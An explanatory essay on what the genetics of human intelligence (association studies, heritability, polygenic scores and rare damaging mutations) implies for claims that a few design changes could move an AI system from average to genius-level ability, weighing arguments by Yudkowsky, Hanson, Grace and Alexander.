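# What the genetics of human intelligence says about large AI gains from a few design changes

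## The claim about a few design changes, and the genetics needed to test it

People differ widely in mental ability, although their brains share nearly all of their design. Some forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) infer from this that a modest amount of design work, or even a handful of well-chosen changes, might lift an AI system from mediocre to brilliant. Findings from behavioural genetics, the study of how differences in DNA go with differences in traits such as test scores, seem to conflict with the idea that a handful of changes could be enough. Geneticists trace differences in human test scores to thousands of places in the genome, nearly all with very small effects. Whether this counts against the forecasters depends on exactly what they claim and on what a study of differences between people can detect.

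Every healthy human brain has a cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, connected in much the same way. How much people differ in performance is hard to measure, because ability has no natural unit. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence*, a page from a research group that studies the pace of AI progress, gives some evidence. In one sitting of the Putnam, a mathematics competition for undergraduates, a third of the entrants scored zero and somebody scored 100. The physicist William Shockley found in 1957 that the top researchers in a laboratory often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive ones, who were also the most numerous. Both examples compare people already selected for ability. They also mix ability with training, motivation and luck, as AI Impacts concedes, so a tenfold gap in output need not mean a tenfold gap in any property of the brain.

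One response comes from Kyle Walsh, a forum commenter who works in genetic epidemiology and neuroscience. He suspects that all human brains run "extremely similar models" and that large IQ differences come from how well the neurons perform or how much stored information a person can recall quickly. Walsh offers this as an intuition, and it states the puzzle fairly but does less to solve it.

### Few changes, or a short distance

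The puzzle has led to two claims about AI that people often confuse. Both concern architecture, which here means the general design of a brain or AI system, not its size or what it has learned. The few-change claim is that a few changes to a mind's architecture are enough to produce a large difference in general ability. The small-distance claim is the weaker claim that the total design work between two levels of ability, such as average and genius, is small compared with the work needed to reach the lower level.

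Suppose two versions of a million-line program differ by three thousand one-character corrections, and the corrected version runs far better. The small-distance claim is true here because making them took little work compared with writing the program, but the few-change claim is false because no five corrections account for the improvement.

The best-known statement of the small-distance claim is a drawing in *My Childhood Role Model* (2008) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The drawing contrasts two scales of intelligence. The everyday scale runs from the "village idiot" to Einstein. On the scale Yudkowsky prefers, a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein are all close together near the left end, and the line extends far to the right, towards minds that nobody has built. He calls the distance between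 the two humans "tiny, in the space of brain designs". He argues that Einstein may have had some minor genetic differences, which he calls "engine tweaks", but that both men have the same brain parts and a chimpanzee could not tell them apart.

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the drawing at a conference in 2006 and objected that Einstein belonged far off to the right. He and Yudkowsky may have been measuring different things. Yudkowsky describes his scale as measuring differences in design. Hofstadter's placement would be natural on a scale of achievement in physics. A small difference in design is compatible with a very large difference in performance.

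In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) used this picture to forecast AI progress. He would be astonished if AI researchers took eighty years to match *Homo erectus*, an early human species, and then another ninety to match *Homo sapiens*, because natural selection took far longer to produce *Homo erectus* from scratch than to get from there to modern humans. He compares human intelligence to the icing on a cake that other apes already have, and argues that anyone able to bake that much cake should manage the icing. He admits that the relative difficulty of the steps could be different for engineers than for evolution, but he sees no evidence for the particular irregularity that would slow AI down at that point. He considers the gap between an average person and Einstein smaller still, so an AI should cross it even faster.

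The psychiatrist Scott Alexander restated the forecast more sharply in Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017), saying that, for all anyone knows, AI could reach the level of an average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein's level the next day. Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, set out the argument that AI would cross the range of human intelligence "in a blink" because human brains are nearly identical. Grace then rejected it because a less intelligent mind may be a damaged copy of a good design.

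Early evidence from game-playing programs went against the forecast. According to figures that AI Impacts gathered, chess programs took roughly forty years to go from a rating of 1300 to 2800, on a scale where a human beginner is near 800 and the world champion near 2800. In checkers, a program could challenge a respectable amateur in 1952, but none beat the second-highest-rated player ever until 1994. Go programs took about 25 years to cover most of the human range. I would not put much weight on this record either way.

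Board games are narrow, computers were slow for most of those decades, and AI Impacts itself allows that general intelligence may behave differently.

On Slate Star Codex, Alexander tried to reconcile the drawing with the chess record by supposing that the range of human intelligence really is vast. On an imaginary "Zoological IQ", a mouse might score 10, a chimpanzee 20, the dullest person 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. An AI project that took five years to reach the chimpanzee would then need almost fifty more to pass Einstein, even at a steady pace. He presented this as a guess that fit the data but still felt wrong to him.

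Yudkowsky clearly holds the small-distance claim, but it is less clear that he holds the few-change claim. He thinks the difference between chimpanzee and human brains lies mostly in their algorithms, but he allows for "any number of neural tweaks" between the two, so he isn't committed to only a few. He comes closest to the few-change claim when he leans towards a future in which one basic algorithmic improvement starts a single AI improving itself. Even then, most of the gain comes from the many later improvements the AI makes. Other writers in the online debate cite human differences as evidence that small tweaks to a mind can have large effects, and it is easy to confuse "small" with "few".

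### Hanson's many tools

The economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky's longest-standing opponent on this question, thinks of intelligence as a large collection of tools, most of them useful only for some tasks. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, an interview from September 2019, he draws on what economists know about innovation to argue that in industry, schooling and competition between firms, most of the value lies in many specific tools and relatively little in the most general ones. If each innovation improves one tool by some percentage, most innovations will be small because most tools are small. Hanson expects minds to follow the same pattern. Something with ten pieces could be simple, with each piece mattering a great deal, but something with 100,000 is not simple.

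Hanson also suggests why people believe otherwise. He thinks they take the mathematician John von Neumann as their model of real intelligence and feel that von Neumann must have had "just five things that were better", not 100,000. That may well describe how some people think, but it isn't evidence about von Neumann. Hanson's evidence is the analogy with innovation, which could fail if minds are unusual. He says his view would shift if he saw examples of single innovations that greatly improved a system's performance, and in particular signs of important architectural differences between human and other primate brains.

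Hanson can accept the small-distance claim, since he and Yudkowsky both think human and chimpanzee brains have much the same architecture. They disagree about how many separate pieces make up an improvement and how quickly those pieces arrive.

In 2010, a commenter on the forum LessWrong suggested that genetics might bear on this claim. The comment appears in *Q&A with Harpending and Cochran*, where the anthropologist Henry Harpending and the physicist Gregory Cochran, who wrote a book on recent human evolution, took questions. The commenter noted that breeders changed the size of dogs fairly easily because size is a simple trait, while complex adaptations are much harder to produce. If intelligence is conceptually simple, single mutations might raise it by increasing something the brain already has, such as its number of cells. If intelligence takes many bits of information to specify, because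 a mind has to fit the details of its surroundings, no single mutation should help much.

The commenter compared the second case to matching a long, arbitrary string of binary digits. If a genome matches 900 digits out of 1,000, a mutation that flips one digit can add at most one match, or a thousandth of the total. Nine out of ten possible flips would lose a match instead.

### What the genetic terms mean

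A human genome is a sequence of about three billion DNA letters, and each person carries two copies, one from each parent. A variant is a place in the sequence where people differ, such as where some copies have an A and others a G. By convention, a variant is common if its rarer form makes up more than 1% of copies and rare if it makes up less. Among 1,000 people there are 2,000 copies, so the variant is common if 600 copies have the G (30%) and rare if only eight do (0.4%).

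Test makers scale IQ so that the average is 100 and the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is 15 points. About two thirds of people score between 85 and 115, and about one in 44 scores above 130. IQ ranks people against each other and has no true zero, so a score of 130 does not mean 30% more intelligence than a score of 100. For the same reason, a gap in IQ points cannot by itself place anyone on Yudkowsky's scale.

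IQ is a measure of general cognitive ability, or *g*. People who do well on vocabulary tests also tend to do well on spatial puzzles and number series, and *g* is a statistical estimate of what the scores have in common. Athletes who sprint well also tend to jump well, and one could compute a general factor for that without knowing whether both abilities have a single bodily cause or many overlapping ones. Similarly, the existence of *g* does not show that a single property of the brain determines intelligence.

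Heritability is the share of the variance in a trait, in one population at one time, that is associated with genetic differences. Variance measures how much people differ and equals the standard deviation squared. IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points, so its variance is 225. If heritability were 50%, genetic differences would account for 112.5 of that, giving a genetic standard deviation of about 10.6 points.

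Heritability can change when the environment does. If every child had the same schooling, less of the remaining difference would come from schooling, and heritability would rise without any change in DNA. Heritability does not divide up any one person's score. We also can't infer from it how many variants are at work, or anything about differences between population groups. If a farmer sows mixed seed in two plots, one fertile and one poor, the height differences within each plot may be entirely genetic while the difference between the plots comes entirely from the soil.

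Heritability does not measure the effects of whatever everyone shares, and this is the limit that matters most for AI. Genes cause people to grow five fingers on each hand, but most differences in finger number among adults come from accidents, so the heritability of finger number is low. Likewise, a gene that was essential to human thought but identical in everybody would contribute nothing to the heritability of IQ.

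Genetic effects are additive when they sum. For example, if each copy of a variant adds 0.2 IQ points, two copies add 0.4, whatever other variants the person carries. If two variants raise IQ only when a person carries both, their effects are not additive.

A trait is polygenic when very many variants influence it, each with a small effect. If a variant's effect is additive, each copy of its helpful form adds *a* IQ points, and that form has frequency *p*, then the variant contributes 2*p*(1 − *p*)*a*² to the variance. For simplicity, assume that the variants are independent, that their effects are equal and that *p* is one half, so that each contributes *a*²/2. With only five variants, to match Hanson's mocking figure of five things, each copy would have to add about 6.7 points to produce the genetic variance of 112.5. With 10,000 variants each copy adds 0.15 points, and with 100,000 it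 adds less than 0.05.

With 10,000 variants, an average person has 10,000 helpful copies out of a possible 20,000. Someone one genetic standard deviation higher has only about 71 more, and these are not at any particular 71 places. Two people picked at random differ at roughly 6,250 of the 10,000 variants. Most of those differences cancel out in the total, but a few edits still could not turn one person into the other.

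### From human differences to AI design

The case against the few-change claim then runs as follows.

1. Differences in ability between people are polygenic.
2. So ability has many small causes.
3. So no few changes to a mind's design yield a large jump in ability.
4. So the same holds for AI.

The opening premise has the best support. Geneticists once hoped to find a "gene for intelligence", or perhaps a dozen. By 2018, when Slate Star Codex published *The Omnigenic Model As Metaphor For Life*, they were computing polygenic scores, which add up the estimated effects of many variants. A score based on more than a thousand genes could predict 10% of the differences in educational attainment. Attainment is a proxy for ability, and 10% leaves much unexplained, but five variants with large effects would have been much easier to find than these many small ones.

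Getting from there to step 2 means drawing conclusions about ability itself from differences in ability, and the example of the fingers shows the risk. Differences between people do not reveal the architecture that all humans share, so the comparison with chimpanzees needs separate treatment. Grace's point about damaged copies also applies here, since a list of the ways a machine can run badly is a poor guide to what would make it better.

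Step 3 generalizes from the variants people happen to carry to all the changes anyone could make. Natural selection has already filtered those variants, and it may have removed the very ones with large effects. A trait can also be polygenic without being complicated, since thousands of variants can each slightly change the same simple setting. The 2010 commenter's example of a simple trait was body size, and human height is highly polygenic.

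Step 4 moves from evolved brains to engineered systems. Yudkowsky points out that evolution has produced a freely rotating wheel only a handful of times, because the half-finished versions are useless, while an engineer can imagine the whole wheel and build it. If some improvements to AI designs also work only when complete, human genetics would not reveal them.

A failure at any step would not undermine Hanson's view, since he bases the conclusion of step 4 on the history of innovation rather than on DNA. The small-distance claim could still be true even if every step held, because ten thousand tiny changes can add up to very little design work.

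## Association studies: thousands of common variants with tiny effects

The evidence that differences in test scores are polygenic comes mainly from genome-wide association studies (GWAS). Researchers scan the whole genome for variants whose carriers differ from non-carriers, on average, in a trait. They don't need a theory of how the brain works or a guess about which genes matter.

### How an association study works

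Researchers give many thousands of people a mental test and collect their DNA. A laboratory chip reads several hundred thousand variants from each person. Software then infers millions more from these, which works because people inherit neighbouring stretches of DNA together.

Next, the researchers analyze the variants one at a time. If people with zero, one and two copies of a variant's G form average 99.7, 100 and 100.3 on the test, each copy goes with an extra 0.3 points. In practice, they fit a line through all the individual scores and adjust for age, sex and ancestry.

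Some variants will seem to matter by luck. Savage, Jansen and Stringer (2018), in *Genome-wide association meta-analysis in 269,867 individuals identifies new genetic and functional links*, tested about 9.3 million variants. If none of them had any effect, around 465,000 would still pass the 5% significance test common in psychology. Geneticists therefore accept a variant only if luck would produce so strong a result less than once in 20 million tests. This threshold, 5 × 10⁻⁸, is 5% divided by a million, which is roughly the number of independent tests in a scan, given that neighbouring variants are correlated.

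A variant associated with a trait does not necessarily affect it. *Results of a "GWAS Plus"* explains that the variant on the chip may simply lie close to the one that does. Geneticists therefore usually count loci, which are stretches of the genome that contain at least one associated variant.

The smaller a variant's effect, the more people a study needs to detect it. If half of all chromosomes carry a variant and it explains 0.02% of the variance in test scores, the formula for additive effects gives 2 × ½ × ½ × *a*² = 0.0002, where *a* is the effect of one copy. Each copy therefore shifts the score by 0.02 standard deviations, or 0.3 IQ points. People with two copies score 0.6 points higher on average than people with none, but scores within each group still have a standard deviation of almost 15 points. Detecting such a small effect amid that variation takes about 200,000 people.

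| Share of variance explained | IQ points per copy, if half of all chromosomes carry the variant | People needed for an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.1 | 4,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.7 | 40,000 |
| 0.02% | 0.3 | 200,000 |
| 0.002% | 0.09 | 2 million |

### Why the early "intelligence genes" failed to replicate

Before genotyping chips became cheap, researchers had to guess which genes might matter and test a few variants in each. *The ATXN1 and TRIM31 genes are related to intelligence* includes a table of these studies, some with samples of only 102, 339, 594 and 828 people. In a sample of 100, the estimated effect of one copy of a variant has a standard error of at least 2.1 IQ points, so an estimate has to reach about four points to be significant even at the 5% level. If the true effect is 0.3 points, every significant estimate is either more than ten times too large or has the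 wrong sign.

Chabris, Hebert and colleagues (2011), in *Most Reported Genetic Associations with General Intelligence Are Probably False Positives*, tried to replicate 12 published associations in nearly 10,000 people: 5,571 Wisconsin high-school graduates and siblings, 1,759 participants in a heart study in Framingham, Massachusetts, and 2,441 Swedish twins. Some variants were missing from two of the samples, which left 32 tests. If each variant had explained just 0.1% of the variance, 10 to 15 tests should have been significant at the 5% level, compared with 1.6 by chance alone. Only one was, for a variant in the gene SSADH, and in the Swedish sample the association ran in the opposite direction.

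Bad data can't explain this, because Chabris and colleagues did replicate established associations. In the Wisconsin sample, carriers of the e4 form of the APOE gene were more likely to have a parent with Alzheimer's disease, and a variant in the FTO gene was associated with higher body weight. They also estimated that all the common variants on the chip together accounted for 47% of the variance in *g* among the Swedes. Larger studies have since produced lower figures, but the estimate suggested that there was a genetic influence on *g* which they could not trace to any single variant.

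APOE is the only candidate gene whose link to intelligence has partly held up. According to the review *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences*, its e4 variant is reliably associated with slightly lower cognitive function at older ages, where it accounts for about 1% of the variance. No other variant of this kind comes close. Yet Chabris and colleagues found no effect of e4 in the Wisconsin sample, whose members were tested at school. The gene seems to affect how well the brain ages but to have little effect on how well it works in youth.

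The early genome-wide scans were also too small. In *Genome-wide quantitative trait locus association scan of general cognitive ability*, Butcher, Davis and colleagues (2008) started with a sample of 7,000 seven-year-olds and made one DNA pool from low scorers and another from high scorers. They compared the pools at more than 500,000 variants, then tested each of the 47 most promising in 3,195 children. Six passed the ordinary 5% test, though two or three would be expected to pass by chance. One of the six had a p-value of 0.0007, which is still more than ten thousand times the present threshold for genome-wide scans. A 2011 scan of over 3,000 people found no variants that met that threshold.

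### What the large scans found

Savage and colleagues combined 14 studies with 269,867 participants, all of European ancestry, so their results are not evidence about differences between population groups. The studies used various tests, mostly of fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems rather than recalling knowledge). They found associations at 205 loci, 190 of them new.

Linking loci to genes takes further steps, such as checking which genes lie nearby and which become more or less active depending on the variant. Savage and colleagues used four such methods and identified 1,016 genes, but only 105 of them turned up in all four. As a group, the genes tend to be active in the brain and involved in the development of the nervous system and the structure of synapses, the connections between neurons. This description is too broad to point to any particular component of intelligence.

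Savage and colleagues' polygenic score predicted up to 5.2% of the variance in intelligence among people outside the study. Davies and colleagues (2018), whose sample partly overlapped with theirs, predicted up to 4.3% in *Study of 300,486 individuals identifies 148 independent genetic loci* and linked 709 genes to general cognitive function.

Luck partly determines which loci pass the threshold. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Genetic overlap between schizophrenia and cognitive performance*, compared Savage's 205 loci with 225 from another scan of similar size and found close matches for only 80. Thousands of variants with effects near or below the limit of detection would produce such a poor match. The direction of the effects is more stable. In separate data on educational attainment, 93% of Savage's significant variants had effects in the same direction as in Savage's scan.

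One of Savage's 14 samples included people from roughly the top 0.03% of ability (an IQ above 150) and a comparison group not selected for ability. Savage and colleagues found no sign that the variants' effects differed between samples. This is a weak check on any single variant, but it doesn't support the idea that exceptional people owe their ability to a few common variants of their own.

About 40% of the half-million volunteers in UK Biobank, a British research database, have no score on its fluid intelligence test, which allows two minutes for 13 questions. *Imputation of fluid intelligence scores reduces ascertainment bias and increases power* (van den Berg et al., 2025) estimated the missing scores from 82 other facts about each person. This increased the sample from about 270,000 to more than 430,000 people and the number of independent associated variants from 385 to 608. Polygenic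 scores became 15% more accurate on average in people from other studies, and the number of genes with rare-variant associations rose from 5 to 26.

Estimating scores from facts such as schooling and income can carry social differences into the genetic results. An earlier attempt with 154 variables had this problem, so the researchers dropped those that seemed to track social circumstances more than ability. They report that the final estimates are genetically similar to measured intelligence. Accuracy also improved in outside samples, which suggests that many of the added associations are real.

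A single test score combines several abilities. Londono-Correa, de la Fuente and colleagues (2026) separated the genetic influences on reaction time, fluid reasoning and crystallized knowledge (what a person has learned, such as vocabulary). The data on crystallized knowledge came from about 439,000 people. They then measured how far each ability shares its genetic influences with psychiatric conditions such as schizophrenia and autism. If every variant affected the three abilities in the same proportions, each condition would have the same genetic correlation with all three. Instead, the correlations differed in size and even in direction. A variant associated with a higher overall score may therefore help with only some of the abilities behind it. This fits Hanson's picture of many tools somewhat better than a single quantity that genes raise or lower.

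### How many variants there are in total

The variants that pass the threshold are only the strongest. Zhang and colleagues estimated how many contribute in all using MiXeR, a statistical tool that van der Meer, Hindley and colleagues (2025) describe in *Mapping the Genetic Landscape of Psychiatric Disorders With the MiXeR Toolset*. Its model assumes that some variants have no effect and that the effects of the rest follow a bell curve centred on zero. The model's two parameters are the share of variants that have an effect and the typical size of those effects.

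Heritability alone can't determine these two numbers, since 1,000 variants with larger effects and 10,000 with smaller ones may add up to the same total. But 1,000 variants would produce some very strong results in a scan and leave most of the genome looking like chance, while 10,000 would produce fewer very strong results and a slight excess of weak ones across much of the genome. The program searches for the pair of numbers that best fits the actual results. It then counts how many of the strongest variants are needed to reach 90% of the heritability due to common variants, which leaves out a long tail of weaker ones.

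Zhang and colleagues estimated that about 10,900 variants affect cognitive performance, or about 10,400 when they used Savage's data. *Bidirectional genetic overlap between bipolar disorder and intelligence* reports 10,300, but it used the same method, so it is not an independent check. Height provides a better check. The MiXeR estimate for height was 9,400 variants, and a later scan with five times as many people found 9,683, which together accounted for all the heritability from common variants.

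The model is based on simplifying assumptions, including that effects are additive and that their size does not depend on how common a variant is. Van der Meer and colleagues accept that real traits break these assumptions to some degree, though the estimates held up reasonably well in simulations. The exact figure hardly matters for the few-change claim, because more than 3,000 variants would remain even if the estimate were three times too high.

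Zhang and colleagues estimated the heritability from common variants at 20%. If 10,900 variants account for 90% of that, the average one explains less than 0.002% of the variance, which is below the value in the last row of the table. For a variant with a frequency of 50%, this is an effect of less than a tenth of an IQ point per copy.

### Whole genomes and the problem of geography

Studies of relatives give much higher heritabilities than 20%, and variants with large effects could explain some of the difference, perhaps variants that genotyping chips don't measure. In *Estimation and mapping of the missing heritability of human phenotypes*, Wainschtein, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for the missing heritability in whole-genome sequences from 347,630 UK Biobank participants. They included about 40 million variants, down to those found on one chromosome in 10,000.

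Some pairs of strangers share slightly more DNA than others. The study estimated heritability from how much more similar those pairs' scores were, without having to identify individual variants. The estimate for the fluid intelligence score was 0.33. Pairs of relatives in the same database gave 0.41, a difference small enough to be due to chance (p = 0.08). The sequenced variants may therefore account for most or all of the additive heritability on this test, although the margin of error leaves room for a real gap.

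Both figures are probably too low for the ability the test measures. When people take this two-minute test twice, their scores correlate at only about 0.6, and the measurement noise counts as non-genetic variance.

Wainschtein and colleagues also had to correct for geography. Suppose a variant with no effect on the brain is more common in one valley than in the next, and the first valley has better schools. Carriers will then score higher on average, and the variant will appear to raise scores when the schools are responsible. Geneticists usually adjust for principal components, numbers that summarize each person's ancestry. For educational attainment and fluid intelligence, the heritability estimates stayed significantly too high even after this adjustment.

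Wainschtein and colleagues therefore sorted the participants into as many as 100 groups by the coordinates of their birthplace and adjusted for the groups as well, in effect comparing people with others from the same area. Such corrections made little difference for most of the other traits in the study. Scores on mental tests seem unusually sensitive to where people grow up, and scans without a comparable correction may overstate what DNA contributes.

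The same paper describes a large effect that a scan did detect. A short deletion in the gene ASGR1, present on 0.8% of chromosomes, raises the level of a blood enzyme by 1.43 standard deviations, which would be 21 points on an IQ scale. The deletion explains about 3% of the variance in the enzyme's level, more than any other of the 12,129 associations across 34 traits. The average common variant among these associations explains 0.023%. For the protein-changing variants that Savage and colleagues linked to intelligence, one copy is associated with a difference of 0.01 to 0.08 standard deviations, or at most 1.2 IQ points.

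Even the stronger variants for intelligence may not be specific to it. Savage and colleagues highlighted a strongly associated variant in the gene SLC39A8 that probably damages the gene's protein. Wainschtein and colleagues found the same variant associated with 14 traits, more than any other variant in their study, and a gene that affects so much of the body is a poor candidate for the basis of a specialized part of the mind.

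### Comparisons between siblings

Adjusting for birthplace does not remove differences between families on the same street. Parents pass on their DNA and also shape the home their children grow up in. If parents with a certain variant read more to their children, the variant will be associated with higher scores even if it has no biological effect on the children. People also tend to choose partners with a similar education, which creates correlations between variants that have no biological connection.

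Comparing siblings avoids this problem because they usually grow up in the same home, and chance decides which of a parent's two copies of a gene each child receives. If the sibling with the higher polygenic score also tends to do better on the test, the parents' income or address cannot be the reason.

In 2026, researchers published a comparison of 4,642 pairs of siblings from UK Biobank. In the sample as a whole, people whose polygenic score was one standard deviation higher did 0.406 standard deviations better on the fluid intelligence test. Between siblings, the difference was 0.355 standard deviations, or 88% as large. If this is right, most of what the score predicts comes from a person's own DNA. But the researchers' company sells polygenic scores, and they withheld the algorithm for constructing this one, so outsiders cannot verify these figures. They did repeat the analysis with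 a published method and a score based on Savage's results, and reached the same conclusion.

Selzam and colleagues reported a larger drop in 2019. They found that polygenic scores for cognitive traits predicted 60% better between families than within them, on average, while height showed no such gap. The company's researchers left out data on educational attainment because associations with schooling shrink more within families, which may partly explain the disagreement. Researchers haven't settled how much of the association is due to family background.

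A genetic effect that holds up between siblings may not come from a change in the brain's architecture. A child with a slight inherited liking for books, for example, may read more, learn more words and do better on the test. The sibling comparison rightly includes this in the effect of the child's DNA, but a variant that works this way does not improve the brain's design.

These doubts give little support to the few-change claim. Social differences can make variants with no effect appear to have a small one, so the true number may be lower than 10,900. But they seem much less likely to hide a common variant with a large effect from every one of these studies.

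### Existing differences and possible changes

The scans are now large enough to rule out some versions of the few-change claim. A variant on 1% of chromosomes that added five IQ points per copy would explain about 0.2% of the variance, and in a sample the size of Savage's its signal would be more than four times as strong as the threshold requires. If a handful of common variants like this separated gifted people from average ones, researchers would have found them by now. The scans could still have missed a variant that only one person in 50,000 carries, and natural selection tends to keep variants with large effects rare.

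Association studies of any size miss genes that are identical in everyone, however essential, just as heritability estimates do. Nor can a larger sample reveal a helpful mutation that has never occurred.

Changing a gene can have a large effect even if its natural variants have small ones. Common variants near the gene HMGCR alter LDL cholesterol by only a few per cent, but statins, which block the enzyme that this gene encodes, often cut it by a third or more. Statins have the larger effect because they alter the gene's function much more than the variants do. Larger changes to some of the genes that Savage and colleagues listed might also greatly raise or lower intelligence, but an association study can't show whether they would.

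A standard scan can also miss variants that work only in combination, because it tests them one at a time. If five variants help the brain only when a person has all of them, and the full set is rare, each will appear to do almost nothing. A change like Yudkowsky's wheel, which is useless until it is complete, would look like this in genetic data.

Association studies are good evidence about the genetic differences people already carry. Thousands of the common ones affect test scores, each only slightly. These studies cannot measure the effect of a genetic change that no participant has.

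## Rare harmful mutations and the broken-machine argument

Association studies work best for common variants, and seriously harmful mutations rarely become common. People might therefore differ in ability largely because each carries a few damaged genes that these studies miss. Grace raised this possibility in 2015 as a reason not to treat the range of human ability as evidence about how hard it is to design a better mind.

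### Rocket cars and dead brains

Suppose someone owns a yard full of rocket cars that look alike, though some reach a few hundred miles per hour and others barely crawl. The owner is also building a car from scratch, and it is still slower than the slowest rocket car. Because the rocket cars are so similar, it seems that the home-made car should become very fast soon after it reaches two miles per hour.

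The slow cars don't necessarily have a worse design. A rocket car may be slow because its fuel tank is broken, which might take an afternoon to fix. Making the home-made car as fast as the repaired rocket car might take two centuries, because its builder still has to do the design work that already went into the rocket car.

Grace adds a more extreme example. A dead person's brain can closely resemble a living one, and AI passed the level of a dead human years ago, but nobody took this as a sign that it was about to pass living humans. When a reader objected that dead brains lack the electrical activity that matters most, she agreed and said that this was her point, since two brains can look alike and still differ in something important.

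Her argument removes one reason for believing the small-distance claim, but it does not show that the claim is false. Anyone who had the full human design and a damaged copy of it would find the step from average to genius short. AI developers have no such design, so they could reach the average level with a poorer design and still have most of the work ahead of them.

The reader who raised the objection about dead brains also wondered whether computers might quickly become better-built versions of a single design. Grace replied that the best existing AI is by definition the best anyone has built, and that with so much effort going into the field, it would be strange if developers had a good design but had only made broken copies that they could easily fix.

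This argument assumes that much of the variation in intelligence comes from harmful mutations, which Grace stated as a possibility. If so, the spread of ability depends on how fast mutations arise and how strongly selection removes them, so people would differ just as much whether the brain was easy or almost impossible to improve. She allowed for an exception if the harm done by a typical mutation is closely related to how hard it is to design a slightly better brain.

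Alexander, on Slate Star Codex, usually likes explanations based on mutation load, the stock of harmful mutations a population carries because new ones keep arising, but he thought this one left too much unexplained. He asked whether the gap between a mouse and an average person isn't still far greater than the gap between an average person and Einstein, whatever makes people differ. He tentatively answered that humans are so much more intelligent than other animals that a person can lose a great deal of intelligence to mutations and still be much cleverer than a chimpanzee. He based his "Zoological IQ" on this reasoning.

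Grace's argument doesn't depend on the answer to Alexander's question. If damage causes the differences between people, those differences are poor evidence about design, whether the range is wide or narrow. But her argument does need the premise about mutations to be true, and geneticists can test that.

### The balance between mutation and selection

Let *u* be the chance that a mutation damages an intact copy of a gene in one generation. Let *s* be the fraction by which a damaged copy reduces the number of children its carrier has. If a fraction *q* of all copies is damaged, mutation adds about *u* to that fraction each generation and selection removes about *sq*. The two are equal when *q* = *u*/*s*.

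For example, suppose *u* is 0.00001 and *s* is 0.01, so that each damaged copy reduces its carrier's number of children by 1% on average. Then *q* is 0.001. In a population with a million copies of the gene, mutation damages ten more copies each generation. When 1,000 copies are damaged, selection removes 1% of them, which is also ten. If the number falls below 1,000, mutation adds more damaged copies than selection removes, and the number rises again.

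The mutation rate in this example is for a whole gene, which can break in many places. A change to one particular DNA letter is roughly a thousand times less likely. If that change were equally harmful, its frequency would settle at about one copy in a million, and even a very large study would include only a carrier or two. Researchers therefore usually pool all the damaging variants in a gene and compare the people who carry any of them with everyone else.

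If each damaged copy in the example lowers IQ by 4.5 points, the formula for additive effects gives a variance of 2 × 0.001 × 0.999 × 4.5², or about 0.04, which is 0.018% of the total variance of 225. A common variant carried on half of all chromosomes would explain as much variance if each copy changed IQ by only 0.3 points, about a fifteenth of the rare mutation's effect. A rare mutation can therefore have a large effect on its carriers while explaining very little of the variation in IQ across the population.

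Mutation load across many such genes could still, in principle, produce the entire human range of IQ. If 5,000 genes behaved like the one in the example, the average person would carry ten damaged copies, and these would account for 90% of the variance in IQ. But if each damaged copy reduced its carrier's number of children by ten times as much, it would be a tenth as common, and the share would fall to 9%. We can't tell from the theory alone which of these is closer to the truth.

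### What sequencing has found

In an early test, *The total burden of rare, non-synonymous exome genetic variants*, Marioni, Penke and colleagues (2014) counted the rare protein-changing variants in 1,596 Scots whose ability had been tested at age 11 and again in their seventies. They expected people with more of these variants to score lower, but found no reliable association at either age. Their count included variants found on up to 1% of chromosomes and gave each the same weight. Most such variants probably do little harm, which would make the effect of the few more harmful ones hard to detect.

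Later studies had far more participants and looked at much rarer variants. In *The impact of rare protein coding genetic variation on adult cognitive function*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2023) analysed the protein-coding DNA of 454,787 UK Biobank participants and considered only variants found on fewer than one chromosome in 100,000. People who carried more protein-truncating variants, which cut a protein short and usually disable that copy of the gene, had less education, slower reactions and lower scores on the fluid intelligence test. The effect was strongest in genes that people seldom carry in broken form, as expected if selection had been removing the broken copies. Rare variants that leave the protein unchanged had no association with test scores or reaction time, so the result is unlikely to come from rare variants being more common in some social groups.

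Chen and colleagues also identified eight individual genes. The 79 people with a truncated copy of KDM5B who took the test scored about 8 IQ points lower on average, and the 16 with a truncated copy of RC3H2 scored about 17 points lower. KDM5B doesn't seem to affect only the mind, since carriers also had weaker grips and less dense bones. People with two damaged copies can have an intellectual disability.

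Van den Berg and colleagues extended the search in *Imputation of fluid intelligence scores reduces ascertainment bias and increases power*, using measured or estimated scores for 438,285 people. They found rare-variant associations in 26 genes, and in all 26 the damaging variants go with lower scores. The estimated loss per carrier ranges from about 4.5 to 16 IQ points. Fourteen of the 26 genes (54%) were already known to cause neurodevelopmental conditions, compared with 13% of all the genes tested. (The final version, published in October 2026, kept the 26 genes but lowered the number of independent common variants to 550.)

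Most of these associations remained when the researchers excluded people with a recorded diagnosis of such a condition. Health records are incomplete, so the sample may still include some people who have one. Still, a mutation in a gene known for causing disability also seems able to lower the score of someone living an ordinary life by several points. These carriers are the closest human equivalent of Grace's cars with broken fuel tanks.

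*Analysis of rare coding variants in schizophrenia-associated genes and generalised cognition* (Fenner, Holmans and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern using a measure of *g* instead of a single short test. Among 76,783 people without schizophrenia, those with damaging variants in genes that rarely tolerate them had lower *g*. The effect was larger for truncating variants in genes linked to schizophrenia.

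Larger pieces of DNA can also go missing or appear twice. According to the review *What can rare variant genetics tell us about cognition and intellectual difficulties?*, Kendall and colleagues looked for these deletions and duplications in 152,728 UK Biobank participants. They compared most of the sample with 1,087 people who carried one of 12 variants linked to schizophrenia and 484 who carried one of 41 linked to other neurodevelopmental disorders. Carriers did worse on all 14 cognitive tests, and nine of the differences remained significant after correction for the number of tests. But the study chose variants already known to cause disease, so it can't show whether other deletions or duplications might improve cognition.

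The effect of damaged genes also seems to change with age. *Common and rare genetic variant associations with cognitive performance across development* (Malawsky, Koko and colleagues, 2026) studied 6,495 children from the Bristol area who took IQ tests at four, eight and sixteen. Rare damaging variants had their strongest association with IQ at age four, when it was about as large as the association with premature birth (Wellcome Sanger Institute, *Links between genetics and cognition change across childhood*). That association had weakened by sixteen, while the association between common variants and IQ grew as the children got older.

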